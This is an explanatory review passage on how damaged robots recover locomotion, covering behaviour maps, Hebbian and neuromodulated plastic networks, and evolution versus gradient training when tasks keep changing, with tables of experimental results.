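The robot stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed the model now predicts for any gait. After the trial of A, the best measured speed is 0.05 and the highest prediction is 0.225, so the robot continues. If C reaches 0.21, the robot would continue only if another gait had a predicted speed above 0.21/0.9 ≈ 0.233. None does, so it would keep C. This rule doesn't guarantee a return to the old speed, because the predictions fall as trials fail. Cully and colleagues also capped the search at 20 trials, and only two of their 240 runs on the six-legged robot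 reached the cap.

### Results on the six-legged robot

The 240 runs covered six conditions, with eight separately built maps and five runs per map in each condition. Cully and colleagues compared the results with those of a classic hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
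| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four damage conditions (excluding the repair), the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials, but 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. Each trial lasted about eight seconds, including five seconds of walking. The robot measured its own progress with a depth camera, so it did not need the external tracking system that the Minitaur relied on.

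Beating the hand-designed gait is an easy test, because nobody designed that gait to cope with damage. In a more informative experiment, Cully and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each lacked one of its parts. They used a simulation because the experiment would have taken months on the physical robot and repeatedly broken it. They removed each of the six legs in turn and recorded the best speed each version found.

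| Where and how the robot searched | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Map, full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Map, gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Map, Bayesian optimisation without the predicted speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Map, gradient-based search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| All 36 numbers, Bayesian optimisation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 36 numbers, gradient-based search | 0.02 | 0.06 |

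Most of the method's performance came from the map. A robot that picked gaits from the map at random still reached four-fifths of the full method's speed after 17 trials, because almost all the gaits in it are good. Without the map, Bayesian optimisation had to search 36 dimensions, far too many to explore in 17 trials. It found no working gait in those trials, and extending the search to 150 helped little.

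### The robotic arm

Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The two dimensions of the arm's map represented the gripper's position. For each position, the map stored the posture in which the eight joints bent most evenly. After damage, each trial's score was based on the gripper's distance from the bin.

The robot arm experiments covered 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, and tested each with 15 maps. In 12 of the 14 conditions, the arm came within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, with a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs. The maps did not contain the postures that would have worked, because these were too different from those of an intact arm.

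### Maps of neural-network policies

Later researchers replaced the 36-number gaits with neural networks. Random changes rarely improve a network with many thousands of weights, so the researchers needed a better way to produce new candidates.

*Map-based Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Kume, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning to fill the map. Its learning method is unstable, and separate training runs can produce quite different policies. This is usually a drawback, but here it helped fill the map with thousands of policies. The simulated six-legged robot could sense its joint angles, which feet touched the ground and the height of the ground at 12 points beneath it, so its policies could respond to the terrain. Bayesian optimisation then chose among the stored policies as before. In one demonstration, a simulated two-legged robot failed to walk when one joint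 lost part of its range of motion, and walked again after switching to another policy.

Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution*, used an evolution strategy instead. Their policies had about 100,000 weights and controlled a simulated four-legged "ant". The computer picked a policy from the map, improved it over ten rounds using 10,000 altered copies per round, and checked after each round whether the result earned a place in the map. The researchers then disabled each of the ant's eight joints and four legs in turn. With maps built for performance in this way, the ant could move in all 12 cases. With a map built by the ordinary genetic version of MAP-Elites, it did no better than standing still.

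The genetic version had filled far more of the map's cells, but with poor policies. A behaviour map therefore needs good entries as well as varied ones. The version whose evolution strategy rewarded only new behaviour also failed to produce useful recoveries.

*Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to prompts. Its archive holds different prompts for planning an embodied agent's actions, and the agent uses them to recover when a plan goes wrong.

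### Choosing the map's dimensions

The failures on the arm show that the designer's choice of dimensions can matter, but it mattered less for the six-legged robot. In simulation, Cully and colleagues got broadly similar results with ten other sets of dimensions, such as the energy used by each leg, and even with six measures picked at random from a list of 63.

Other methods, such as *AutoQD* (2025), find the dimensions automatically. *AutoQD* then changes the simulated robot's mass to see which policies still work. Many perform badly, as expected, but the robot needs only a few that still work.

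Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a network to compress the posture of a real four-legged robot into two numbers, which they used as the dimensions. The designer still decides which sensor readings go into the network. Grillotti and colleagues warn that leaving out the rear leg joints would probably make rear-leg movements less varied, and so make recovery worse when a rear leg breaks.

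### From simulation to a real body

No simulator matches a real robot exactly. The best simulated gaits reached about 0.40 m/s, while the undamaged physical robot walked at a median of 0.32 m/s. The Gaussian process corrects for this mismatch along with the damage, because it models the difference between predicted and measured speed, whatever the cause. It can also compensate for some changes in the ground. In simulation, robots that were missing a leg and used a map built on flat ground found gaits above 0.2 m/s in fewer than 15 trials on slopes of up to 10 degrees, uphill or downhill. They did worse on steeper slopes.

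Correcting the predictions helps only if some stored gait still works on the damaged body. This is more likely for a robot with six legs, which can walk in many ways, than for a robot with few ways to move.

Grillotti and colleagues used a model learned from the robot's own movements instead of a hand-built simulator. Their robot collected five hours of data by walking, and the computer used these data to build the model, in which the policy could practise. A single network produces all the gaits, and an extra input tells it which one to use. After damage, the robot chose among them with the same trial-and-error method. Their method outperformed the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, with only two runs each, and in five of nine in simulation. In simulated failures of whole legs, a rival method with eight near-optimal gaits did better. Because one network produces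 all the gaits, some of them rely on the same legs and fail together.

### Recovering without resets

Intelligent Trial and Error assumes that each trial starts from the same state. For a walking robot, this usually means that somebody has to put it back, which is impractical if the robot is alone in a collapsed building. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let the robot learn while it continues its task. Their map holds about 1,500 three-second actions, arranged by where each one takes the robot. The robot plans a route, carries out the first action, compares its actual position with the predicted one, corrects its predictions and plans again.

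A real six-legged robot with its right middle leg removed learned to walk to a series of targets. In one arena it needed a median of 13 actions per target, compared with 28 for a robot that planned the same way but didn't learn. In another it needed 18 instead of 25. In simulation, the learning robot regained between 52% and 80% of its original ability, measured by the number of actions needed per target. However, the real robot relied on an external tracking system and already knew where the obstacles were. Planning could also take most of a minute before each action, so 13 actions might take ten minutes.

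Allard and colleagues point out that the original map stores many ways to do one thing, walk forward, while the reset-free version stores only one way to do each of many things. They built a layered map that stores many ways to do many things. Its lowest layer contains movements of single legs, and higher layers combine these into steps and longer movements. In the hardest maze test on a physical robot with a missing leg, the robot needed 43% fewer actions with this map than with the best earlier method. They also describe giving the robot dozens of maps, each built for a different kind of damage or floor, and having it use the one that best fits what it observes.

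A gait that does well in a short trial may also get worse with continued use. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) ran each candidate gait on damaged simulated robots for 12 seconds beforehand and recorded how its quality changed. After new damage, the robot used these records to interpret trials of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Across 108 simulated tasks, the final gait scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than with a baseline modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error, and the share of very poor outcomes was 28 percentage points lower.

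Kim also compared the new method with a robot that kept its old gait. The new method's final quality was 0.086 higher, which implies that the baseline did slightly worse on average than not adapting. The baseline chose from only 24 gaits and was not an exact copy of the original method, so this result is weak evidence about a map of 13,000 gaits. Kim's method also had prior experience with the same three types of damage, though on different legs, and its absolute scores were still low when a leg was broken or missing.

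Another approach is to diagnose the damage first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots*, Verma, Nair and colleagues (2019) criticise behaviour maps for needing a lot of computation and repeated trials. Their system compares a damaged robot's sensor readings from a single trial with those of a healthy simulated robot, and a network identifies the type of damage from the differences. The robot's single policy takes this diagnosis as an extra input. Unlike a behaviour map, the system relies on a fixed list of damage types, so it has no correct label for damage that nobody anticipated.

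*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) tests how well a robot can recover without a stored map. In its benchmark, soft robots with previously unseen bodies get nine trials to recover, and each body's score is the worse of its results under two patterns of damage. Researchers can use this benchmark to judge how much a map or other prior knowledge adds.

### Inspecting the map before release

A manufacturer can replay every gait in the map before selling the robot and delete any that look dangerous. Damage changes the predicted speeds but not the stored gaits, so the robot can only use gaits that are in the map. A robot that adjusts its network's weights, like the Minitaur, has no fixed set of gaits that the manufacturer can check in advance.

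But every replay shows an intact body. The same 36 numbers produce a different movement when a leg is missing, and a damaged robot may flip over, so each trial carries some physical risk. Cully and colleagues excluded every posture in which the simulated arm hit itself, but a joint with a permanent 45-degree offset changes the shape of the whole arm, so a posture that was safe before may no longer be. They say only that the map makes such collisions much less likely.

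Neural-network policies are harder to inspect because their movements depend on what the robot senses, so one replay shows only one possible case. Some newer systems also add entries to their archives after release. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes a continual-learning system that builds its archive of policies while the environment changes, so nobody can review the complete archive in advance.

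## Can a network rewire itself while it runs?

A network can change its own weights while it runs, using a rule that evolution found beforehand. Simulated robots have learned to walk this way from random weights, in fewer than 100 time steps and without receiving any score. In many of these networks the weights keep changing, and sometimes these changes drive the gait instead of improving it. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but researchers have also tested two robots with legs and some simple ones with wheels.

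### Evolving the rule instead of the weights

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire the other. Hebbian rules for artificial networks take their name from him, and researchers often use a general version called the ABCD rule:

Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

Here Δw is the change in the weight, oᵢ is the output of the sending neuron and oⱼ is the output of the receiving neuron. Evolution sets the other five numbers:

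- A responds to the two neurons together. If A is positive, the weight rises when both outputs have the same sign and falls when their signs differ.
- B responds to the sending neuron alone.
- C responds to the receiving neuron alone.
- D pushes the weight in the same direction at every update, whatever the neurons do.
- η is the learning rate, which scales the whole change.

Suppose a connection has a weight of 0.30, with η = 0.1, A = 0.5, B = −0.2, C = 0.1 and D = 0.01. The sending neuron's output is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5.

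- The A term is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20.
- The B term is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.
- The C term is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- With D, the total is 0.20 − 0.16 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.10.
- Multiplying by η gives Δw = 0.01, so the weight rises to 0.31.

If the receiving neuron's output were −0.5 instead, the total would be −0.40 and the weight would fall to 0.26. The five coefficients stay fixed throughout the robot's life, but the weight keeps changing with what the robot senses and does.

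The formula contains no reward. The score is used only in the outer loop, which favours rules that lead to good walking, whereas the Minitaur and the six-legged robot with a behaviour map both needed a score after every trial.

The idea goes back to evolutionary robotics. *Evolution of Adaptation Rules*, a project page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes encoding Hebbian rules for tiny networks in a robot's genetic string so that the robot can adapt to unpredictable changes. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews early experiments in which networks with changing weights handled the move from simulation to a real wheeled robot better than networks with fixed weights. It also describes studies in which recurrent networks with fixed weights did just as well, because their hidden state could store the necessary information. The review calls the evolution of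 changing weights at that stage a proof of concept.

### Learning to walk from random weights

*Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (Najarro and Risi, 2020) applied the idea to much larger networks and gave every connection its own ABCD rule. The robot was a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints. Its network had 12,288 connections with five coefficients each, so the outer loop had to find 61,440 coefficients. The outer loop used an evolution strategy that tested 500 altered copies of the coefficients per round. For each copy, a network with random starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1 controlled the robot for 1,000 time steps, and the rules updated every weight at every step. The copy's score was the distance the robot walked. Because the weights start at random in every run, the coefficients have to work from many different starting points.

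Najarro and Risi evolved the rules on two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested the network on a body with a damaged left front leg, which it had never controlled. For comparison, they used the same evolution strategy to find fixed weights.

| Body | Hebbian network (distance) | Fixed weights (distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, used in evolution | 1,051 | 1,604 |
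| Right front leg damaged, used in evolution | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged, new | 452 | 68 |

The Hebbian network walked more than six times as far as the fixed one with the new injury, but about a third less far with the intact body. To find out how long the weights took to become useful, Najarro and Risi stopped the updates at different moments and measured how well the robot did. The network needed between 30 and 80 steps, at most 8% of a run, so this delay cannot explain the whole gap on the intact body. Najarro and Risi suggest that the larger number of coefficients may also take longer to search for.

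The distances in the table are averages over 100 runs, but they come from the best networks of a single evolutionary search. Results on the new injury varied widely, and Najarro and Risi could not explain why some networks coped with it and others did not. The figure of 452 is therefore evidence of what the method can achieve, but a developer who evolved one network could get a much worse result. Najarro and Risi suggest that reliable recovery would require evolving the rules on many kinds of damage.

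The changing weights could also repair themselves. When Najarro and Risi set a third of them to zero during a run, the robot faltered briefly, and the weights had recovered ten steps later. When they held all the motor commands at their maximum for 100 steps, the robot was walking well again about 50 steps after they released the commands.

### Sharing rules between connections

If every connection has its own rule, evolution has to set five times as many numbers as there are weights. It might use them to encode one particular solution, connection by connection, without finding a general way to learn. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (Palm, Najarro and Risi, 2020) examines this possibility by making connections share rules. An animal's genes hold far too little information to specify every connection in its brain, and this limit is the "genomic bottleneck"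 of the title.

They first repeated the original experiment with new code and more bodies. They evolved networks on four versions of the simulated ant, then tested them on a fifth, whose front legs were 50% longer. On average, the Hebbian network walked 364 units, the fixed network 202, and a recurrent network with fixed weights 314. These averages are close together compared with the spread of the runs, which had standard deviations of 115 to 174. The replication confirms that Hebbian rules can teach a random network to walk, but its evidence for an advantage on new bodies is much weaker.

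When each rule was shared by an average of 32 or more connections, the robot hardly moved, even on the standard body. The search had to find useful rules and also assign them to connections, and it made little progress on the assignments. A different optimiser raised the distance on the standard body to 555, still well below the 928 reached with separate rules.

A direct search for a compact set of learning rules had failed. Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, found one by starting with a separate rule for each connection and merging similar rules as evolution went on. This greatly reduced the number of evolved coefficients and made the robot more robust to unfamiliar conditions.

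Palm and colleagues also point out that the robot never observes its reward, so it cannot adapt if the goal changes. A network evolved to make a robot walk forward may learn to do so with a damaged leg, but its rules give it no way to discover that the owner now wants the robot to walk backward.

### Tests on physical robots

In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) moved evolved Hebbian rules onto real legged robots. They evolved three kinds of network to control a simulated six-legged robot with 18 motors, modelled on a dung beetle. One had fixed weights, one was a recurrent network with fixed weights, and one had 4,352 changing weights. In simulation, the robot walked about equally well with all three, and slightly better with the recurrent network.

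The physical robot barely moved from its starting position in 20 seconds under either of the two networks with fixed weights. With the best Hebbian network, it walked at about 7 centimetres per second. It began walking when its feet touched the floor and stopped when somebody picked it up, although nobody had programmed this behaviour.

The team also evolved rules for a gecko-like robot with 16 motors, using only flat ground and an undamaged body. The physical robot's approximate speeds were:

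| Condition | Speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|
| Flat ground | 12 |
| Uneven wooden blocks | 6 |
| One leg locked in place | 5 |
| Both front legs locked in place | 4 |

These are the strongest results for Hebbian rules on hardware, but the comparison on the beetle robot gave them an advantage. The usual way to prepare a fixed policy for a real robot is to vary mass, friction or motor properties in simulation, and Leung and colleagues did none of this during evolution. Their simulated robot's mass was also distributed more symmetrically than the real one's. The experiment therefore shows that Hebbian rules can make up for an inaccurate simulator, but not that they beat a fixed policy trained with such variation. The team lists combining Hebbian rules with such variation as future work. They did not run the other networks on the gecko robot.

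### Weights that settle and weights that cycle

Hebbian updates can easily run out of control. A strong connection makes the receiving neuron more active, which can strengthen the connection further. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) studied how to prevent this and how the weights behave when it is prevented. All their experiments were in simulation.

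They combined three measures:

- **Normalisation.** After each update, the computer divides all the weights in a layer by the largest one, ignoring its sign. Weights of 0.5, −1 and 2 become 0.25, −0.5 and 1, so no weight can go beyond 1 or −1.
- **Slower updates.** The network still chooses an action at every time step, but its weights change less often.
- **Averaged activity.** The ABCD rule uses each neuron's average output over several recent steps instead of its latest output.

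On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the plain ABCD rule scored 3,370, about the same as fixed weights. Normalisation raised the score to 6,385, and all three measures together raised it to 7,394. But on another two-legged robot, normalisation alone scored slightly higher than all three together.

With normalisation, the weights tend either to settle at fixed values or to cycle repeatedly through the same sequence of values. Both are attractors, which are states or cycles towards which a changing system moves.

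Weights can settle even if the updates never stop. Suppose a layer has two weights, 1 and 0, and every update adds 0.2 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The first update gives 1.2 and 0.1, and normalisation divides both by 1.2 to give 1 and 0.083. Repeating these steps brings the second weight to 0.153, then 0.211, and gradually towards 0.5. At 1 and 0.5, an update gives 1.2 and 0.6, which normalisation turns back into 1 and 0.5. Without normalisation, both weights would grow for ever.

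But the outputs of a walking robot's neurons rise and fall with each stride, so the updates do too, and the weights can cycle in time with the legs. Averaging the outputs removes much of this rhythm. If a neuron's output alternates between 0.9 and −0.5, its average over a whole number of cycles is a steady 0.2. In HalfCheetah, the weights and the motor commands both cycled mainly at about 4 and 8 times per second. At 20 time steps per second, a ten-step average covers two full cycles at the slower frequency.

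Dittrich and colleagues varied the update rate and the length of the average on HalfCheetah, with 1,440 test runs for each combination. The table gives the share of runs in which the weights settled.

| Steps averaged | 1 update per second | 5 per second | 10 per second | 20 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 99.9% | 64.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 81.7% | 55.0% | 36.6% |
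| 10 | 99.9% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.9% |

One update per second made almost every network settle but lowered performance, especially without averaging. The test for settling was also lenient. A network passed if its average weight change per step was more than 10% smaller after the first twentieth of the run than during it, so the weights of some networks in the table may have kept changing, only more slowly.

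### Switching the updates off

Dittrich and colleagues then froze the weights partway through a run. A HalfCheetah whose weights had been cycling could no longer move forward, while one whose weights had settled kept running almost as before.

The cycling weights were therefore producing part of the gait. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that evolution had tuned the weights and the body to move together, and had not created a way of learning. Freezing the weights to stop a robot from changing may not be a safe fallback, because a robot with cycling weights could fall over.

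Not every network with cycling weights needs them to keep changing. Najarro and Risi's ant also had weights that followed a repeating path, but it still performed well when they froze those weights after 80 steps. The two experiments used different bodies, and Dittrich and colleagues normalised their weights while Najarro and Risi left theirs unbounded. A developer would have to test each network to know whether it can work without updating its weights.

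In another experiment, a HalfCheetah with settled weights ran into a hanging 50-kilogram pendulum that it had never encountered during evolution. Its reward dropped, its weights changed sharply for a moment, and it recovered its gait. The weights then returned almost exactly to their earlier values. This is useful for stability, but continual learning requires a network to build on earlier experience, which it does not do if it always returns to the same weights.

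Designers cannot fully control whether a network's weights cycle or settle. Dittrich and colleagues evolved 60 networks for a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Half used normalisation alone, and all 22 of these that learned to walk steadily had cycling weights. The other half also used slow updates and long averages, and 25 of these walked steadily, but only nine of the 25 had weights that settled.

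When the team evolved networks on a simulated ant, both intact and with two kinds of leg damage, every network's weights ended up cycling, even with the settings meant to prevent it. The team suggests that cycling may help a network adapt when different bodies need different gaits. These networks did better on new leg injuries than a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but considerably worse on the bodies used in training. Whether the weights settle or cycle also affects how predictable a robot's later behaviour is.

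### Controlling when connections change

With the plain ABCD rule, every connection keeps changing all the time. Neuromodulation adds a signal that controls how much a connection may change. In animals, chemicals such as dopamine do this. In an artificial network, the simplest version multiplies the update by a number m:

Δw = m × η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

In the worked example above, the weight was due to rise by 0.01. It still rises by 0.01 if m is 1, stays the same if m is 0, and falls by 0.01 if m is −1. The signal m comes from modulatory neurons inside the network, so one part of the network can turn learning on or off in another.

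In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (2008), Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues tested whether evolution would use modulatory neurons, which random mutations could add or remove. The simulated task was a T-shaped maze in which the reward sometimes moved to a different arm. Networks that could evolve modulatory neurons learned better than networks that could not. In a second phase, mutations could remove modulatory neurons but not add them. The networks still kept them, which suggests that learning depended on them.

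Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, evolved neuromodulated networks to navigate simulated mazes from images alone. The goal moved partway through each network's life, so the network had to explore again. It never received the reward as an input, but a bright square appeared in the image when it reached the goal. In some of the evolved networks, certain neurons responded strongly to this square. These networks had evolved a way to recognise success, which Hinton and Nowlan's model assumed. Other networks had no obvious neurons of this kind.

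The evolved networks solved a maze with four possible goals. Three gradient-based methods, including MAML, did poorly when they received only the images, but one of them, RL², solved the maze once it also received its reward, its previous action and a signal that the attempt had ended. The evolved networks' advantage therefore depended partly on the lack of information that a designer could often provide.

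Modulatory signals can be hard to interpret. *Born to Learn* concludes from many experiments that neuromodulation helps learning to evolve, but networks that perform equally well may use it differently. *Backpropamine* (2020) describes networks that acquired neuromodulation through gradient training instead of evolution. A good reward tended to produce a negative modulatory signal in one successful network and a positive signal in another. An inspector who worked out how one network learns could not assume that the next one learns the same way.

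### Adding Hebbian change after evolution

The methods above evolve the learning rule. In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?*, Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues (2025) instead used a genetic algorithm to find fixed weights, and added Hebbian changes only while the robot ran. After each run, the robot went back to its evolved weights, which prevents lasting forgetting but means it has to adapt again next time.

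They tested a simulated e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in a T-shaped maze. It had to turn right if a light was on and left if it was off. While it ran, the computer kept calculating its current fitness F, a number between 0 and 1, and set the learning rate to

base rate × max(0.2, F).

With a base rate of 0.002, the learning rate is 0.0004 for a robot doing badly (F = 0.1) and 0.0018 for one doing well (F = 0.9), so the weights change most slowly when the robot is doing worst. Hammami and colleagues chose this to strengthen successful behaviour and prevent erratic changes. The rule also averages the neurons' joint activity over time and keeps every weight between −2 and 2.

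The robot ran once in each direction in the original maze, in a maze with two added obstacles and in one with four. The fixed network reached the goal in both runs of the original maze but in none of the four runs with obstacles. With Hebbian changes, the robot succeeded in all six. Six runs are very few, and the fitness calculation included the robot's distance from the goal, which a simulator can compute exactly but a real robot would have to measure.

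In a separate experiment, Hebbian changes helped a robot that had evolved in bright light find its way in dim light. But when Hammami and colleagues used the same learning rate in bright light, the robot turned left too early and got stuck against a wall, although it had completed that task without any learning. The obstacle experiment used a base learning rate more than 100 times lower, which the researchers had tuned by hand. They propose that the robot should detect how much its surroundings have changed and stop learning when they are familiar.

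## Does evolution beat gradient training when tasks keep changing?

In small simulated tasks that keep changing, evolution often balances new learning against forgetting better than gradient training does, but it fails badly on some. In language models, an evolution strategy can roughly match reinforcement learning on a new task, but researchers disagree about how much it damages older skills. On real robots, several of the fastest ways to adapt use gradient training without evolution.

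### How gradient training loses plasticity

A network trained with gradients on one task after another often learns each new task less well than a fresh network would. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this loss of plasticity. The network may fail to fit the new training data, or it may fit the data but do badly on unseen examples.

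One common symptom is a growing number of dormant neurons, which output almost zero for every input. For example, a neuron might compute 0.5x − 3 and replace negative results with zero. If its inputs x are always between 0 and 4, the result is never above −1, so the neuron always outputs 0. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.51 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the weight.

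Another symptom is weights that drift far from their starting values, usually by growing. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that as networks lost plasticity, more of their neurons had constant output and their average weight grew. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how large weights can slow learning. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient ten times smaller, so each training step has less effect.

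It is unclear which of these changes cause the loss and which only accompany it. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) tested the leading explanations and found that none worked in every setting. The symptoms also do not rise together. When *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared eight training methods on image recognition, the networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights. Dormant neurons receive no gradient to offset weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every weight slightly, so their weights keep shrinking.

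Most remedies for loss of plasticity target a symptom. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) lists several, including resetting dormant neurons and penalising large weights.

### Twenty tasks in a row

In October 2026, Nisioti and colleagues used simulated tasks to test whether evolution has the same problem. For most of the robots described so far, evolution finished before the robot entered service. In this study, it continued while the tasks changed, so evolution was itself the learning process.

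| Environment | What the policy has to do | Weights in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 386 |
| Acrobot | Swing a two-part pendulum above a set height | 435 |
| MountainCar | Drive a weak car up a hill | 371 |
| MiniGrid | Find a goal in an empty room | 7,758 |
| HalfCheetah | Run on two legs | 19,590 |
| Kinetix | Solve physics puzzles from images | 1,128,256 |

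Nisioti and colleagues changed the tasks by adding a fixed error to the sensor readings, altering the physics (a longer pole or stronger gravity, for example), or reversing the actions, so that the command for "left" moved the cart right. In MiniGrid they changed the size of the room, and in Kinetix they loaded a new puzzle. Every run had 20 tasks in a row, either a series of different tasks or two tasks that alternated ten times. No method received a signal that the task had changed.

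They compared an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA) with five kinds of reinforcement learning. The first was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Three others were versions of PPO designed for continual learning:

- ReDo resets dormant neurons.
- TRAC pulls the weights back towards their starting values.
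- C-CHAIN discourages updates that also change the policy's behaviour in unrelated situations.

The fifth kept a population of PPO learners, in which the worst regularly copied the best. Within each environment, every method had the same number of simulated steps per task.

The main score was the trade-off figure, learning accuracy minus forgetting. Nisioti and colleagues rescaled the results so that an untrained network scores 0 and the best learner in each setting has a learning accuracy of 1.

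ES was the clear winner in eight of the 18 settings, meaning it had the best score and was significantly better than every reinforcement-learning method. No reinforcement-learning method was a clear winner in any setting. In each of the other ten, either the GA won or there was no clear winner.

The GA was best at learning new tasks, with the highest learning accuracy in ten of the 18 settings, but it forgot more than ES in all 18. The continual versions of PPO had a similar tradeoff. For example, C-CHAIN learned better than plain PPO in 15 settings but forgot more in over half of them.

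Evolution did not show the usual pattern of plasticity loss. In CartPole with reversed actions, 14% of PPO's neurons were dormant after the first task and 50% after the twentieth. Under ES and the GA, the share averaged 24% and did not rise as the tasks changed. The GA's weights grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the three simplest environments, yet it kept learning. Mutations change weights directly, without needing a gradient.

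### Was the comparison fair to PPO?

Nisioti and colleagues tuned every method on tasks that stayed the same, which put PPO at a disadvantage when the tasks changed. They cut PPO's updates per task to an eighth in an appendix experiment. In Acrobot with sensor errors, its learning accuracy then rose from 0.61 to 1.00, and its score on a task after training on the next one rose from 0.48 to 0.76. PPO in the main comparison ran on different training code and scored only 0.44 and 0.29 on the same two measures.

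Part of PPO's apparent loss of plasticity therefore came from training too much on each task. But PPO still forgot earlier tasks when it made fewer updates. When two CartPole tasks with different pole lengths alternated, PPO with fewer updates kept about two-thirds of the best possible result, while ES kept all of it. With reversed actions, PPO kept none of it and ES kept 0.46. ES's advantage in stability looks better supported than its advantage in learning.

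### Regions that solve both tasks

Nisioti and colleagues suggest that ES forgets less because it settles in wide regions of weight space, where many slightly different networks solve the task. A wide region for the old task is more likely to overlap with a region for the new one, and a network in the overlap can solve both tasks.

Suppose a network has a single weight, and any value from 1 to 4 solves task A while any value from 3 to 6 solves task B. A method that settles at 1.2 for A and 5.8 for B has to relearn each task whenever that task returns. ES scores altered copies of its network, so it moves the weight away from the edges of a task's range, where some copies fail. If most alterations are smaller than 0.4, the weight rises from A's range to about 3.4 when training switches to B. Nearly all the copies then solve B, so the weight stays near 3.4, which also solves A.

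The GA can reach the same overlap, but nothing keeps it there. Every weight from 3 to 6 is equally good on B, so its population may drift to 5 and no longer do well on A. Nisioti and colleagues saw this in an artificial problem with two weights. ES stayed in the overlap, while the GA ended there in only one of 24 runs. The result depended on the size of the changes each method tried. With much smaller mutations, the GA stayed in 21 of 24 runs, and with changes wider than the overlap, ES left it too.

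To test the idea on the trained policies, the researchers made 64 randomly altered copies of each network, changing each layer by a tenth of its size, and counted how many solved both the current task and the next. Methods with more such copies tended to score higher on learning minus forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The researchers also measured how large a change a network could take before half its copies failed. In the simpler environments, this change was typically 3.9 times as large for ES as for PPO.

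These results support the explanation, but width does not fully explain ES's advantage. In Kinetix, ES learned the puzzles better than PPO even though their regions were about equally wide when measured by score. A wide region also helps only if it contains solutions to the next task, and no method could solve a new Kinetix puzzle before training on it.

### Where evolution failed

In HalfCheetah, reinforcement learning scored higher than ES or the GA, even when the task never changed. Running well requires finely tuned weights. Gradient steps can reach a narrow range of good weights, but ES averages over altered copies of the network, many of which fall outside that range. However, ES forgot less. When two sensor errors alternated, it kept 0.39 of the best result after a change, while the population of PPO learners kept at most 0.20. A version of that population that also tuned its own training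 settings during a run kept more than ES, but Nisioti and colleagues left it out of the comparison because no other reinforcement-learning method could do this.

When the order of the actions was reversed in Acrobot and MountainCar, ES learned one order but never the other. After the switch, nearly all the altered copies of its network failed equally badly, so their scores didn't show how to improve it. PPO got stuck in the same way in MountainCar. Only the GA fully learned both orders, and it forgot each one while learning the other.

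Reversals caused a similar problem in earlier experiments on simulated robots. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution, describes a task in which the robot had to run forward in some episodes and backward in others. When offspring inherited their parents' trained weights, evolution got stuck on running backward, and discarding those weights worked better. Inheriting them worked better when the target was a speed that rose slightly each time, because the previous solution was close to the next one.

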